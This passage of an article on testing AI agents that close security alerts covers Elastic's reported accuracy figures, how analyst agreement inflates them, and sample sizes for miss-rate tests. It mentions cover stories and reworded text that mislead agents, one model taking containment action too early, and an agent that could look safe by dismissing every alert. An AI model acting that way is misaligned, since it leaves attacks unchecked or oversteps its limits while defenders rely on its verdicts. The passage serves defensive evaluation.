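The fallback also works only if analysts can still search the SIEM themselves and reach a verdict without the agent's suggestion. The SOC needs an engineer who can check the agent's lessons and rules, and an administrator who can replace its credentials without cutting off other systems. Hiring a managed service to supply these skills may not work if the same fault has affected its other customers.

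A team could practice triaging one category of alert without the agent for half a day each month, and measure how quickly the backlog grows. The team could also compare its verdicts, which the agent would not have influenced, with the agent's.

### Tests before an agent may close alerts

Defenders are better off finding an agent's weaknesses before it has permission to close alerts. Elastic says customers can adopt its AI tools, including a workflow that closes false positives, at their own pace. A cautious customer could let the agent give verdicts at first, compare them with analysts' decisions, and only then allow it to close alerts.

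Elastic's own SOC shows why this comparison needs care. Musquez reports that the share of correct AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after the agents received more context, including instructions for each detection rule and outcomes of past cases. In another article, Musquez explains that Elastic decided to let the AI close 12% of cases on its own, based on its accuracy at each confidence level.

But the 92% measures how often the AI agreed with analysts who could see its verdict. A button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" lets an analyst accept the verdict, fill in the closing notes and close the case with one click. If a cover story fools both the agent and the analyst, the wrong verdict counts as correct and can then support the same mistake in a later case.

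A high rate of agreement can also hide missed attacks. Musquez gives the example of a detection rule that fires 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time but would miss both true positives.

A more useful test would count how many alerts about known attacks the agent closes. If it closes none for 59 varied attacks, the SOC can be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of similar attacks. Showing a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 varied attacks. Repeating one attack 300 times would not be enough, because the agent may give the same answer every time.

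*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) proposed in November that SOCs use four practical tests to evaluate agents before they close alerts. It draws on the 2023 breach of 3CX, which makes business phone software. Attackers hid malware in the company's genuine, signed application, and some customers at first took the security warnings for false alarms. A similar case would be a demanding test for an agent, because the reassuring facts, such as the known supplier and the valid signature, were true.

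*OpenSec* (2026) found GPT-5.2 too ready to contain supposed attacks. GPT-5.2 took containment action at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the exercise before acting. The test does not measure whether agents wrongly close alerts, so a cautious result would not show that an agent is safe to close them. An agent can avoid harmful containment by dismissing every alert.

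After a failure, the SOC should rerun its tests, adding reworded versions of the text that misled the agent, before letting it close alerts again. Corrections can introduce new errors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, finds that SOCs still lack a formal, auditable way to feed outcomes back into their filters without creating "attacker-controlled blind spots".
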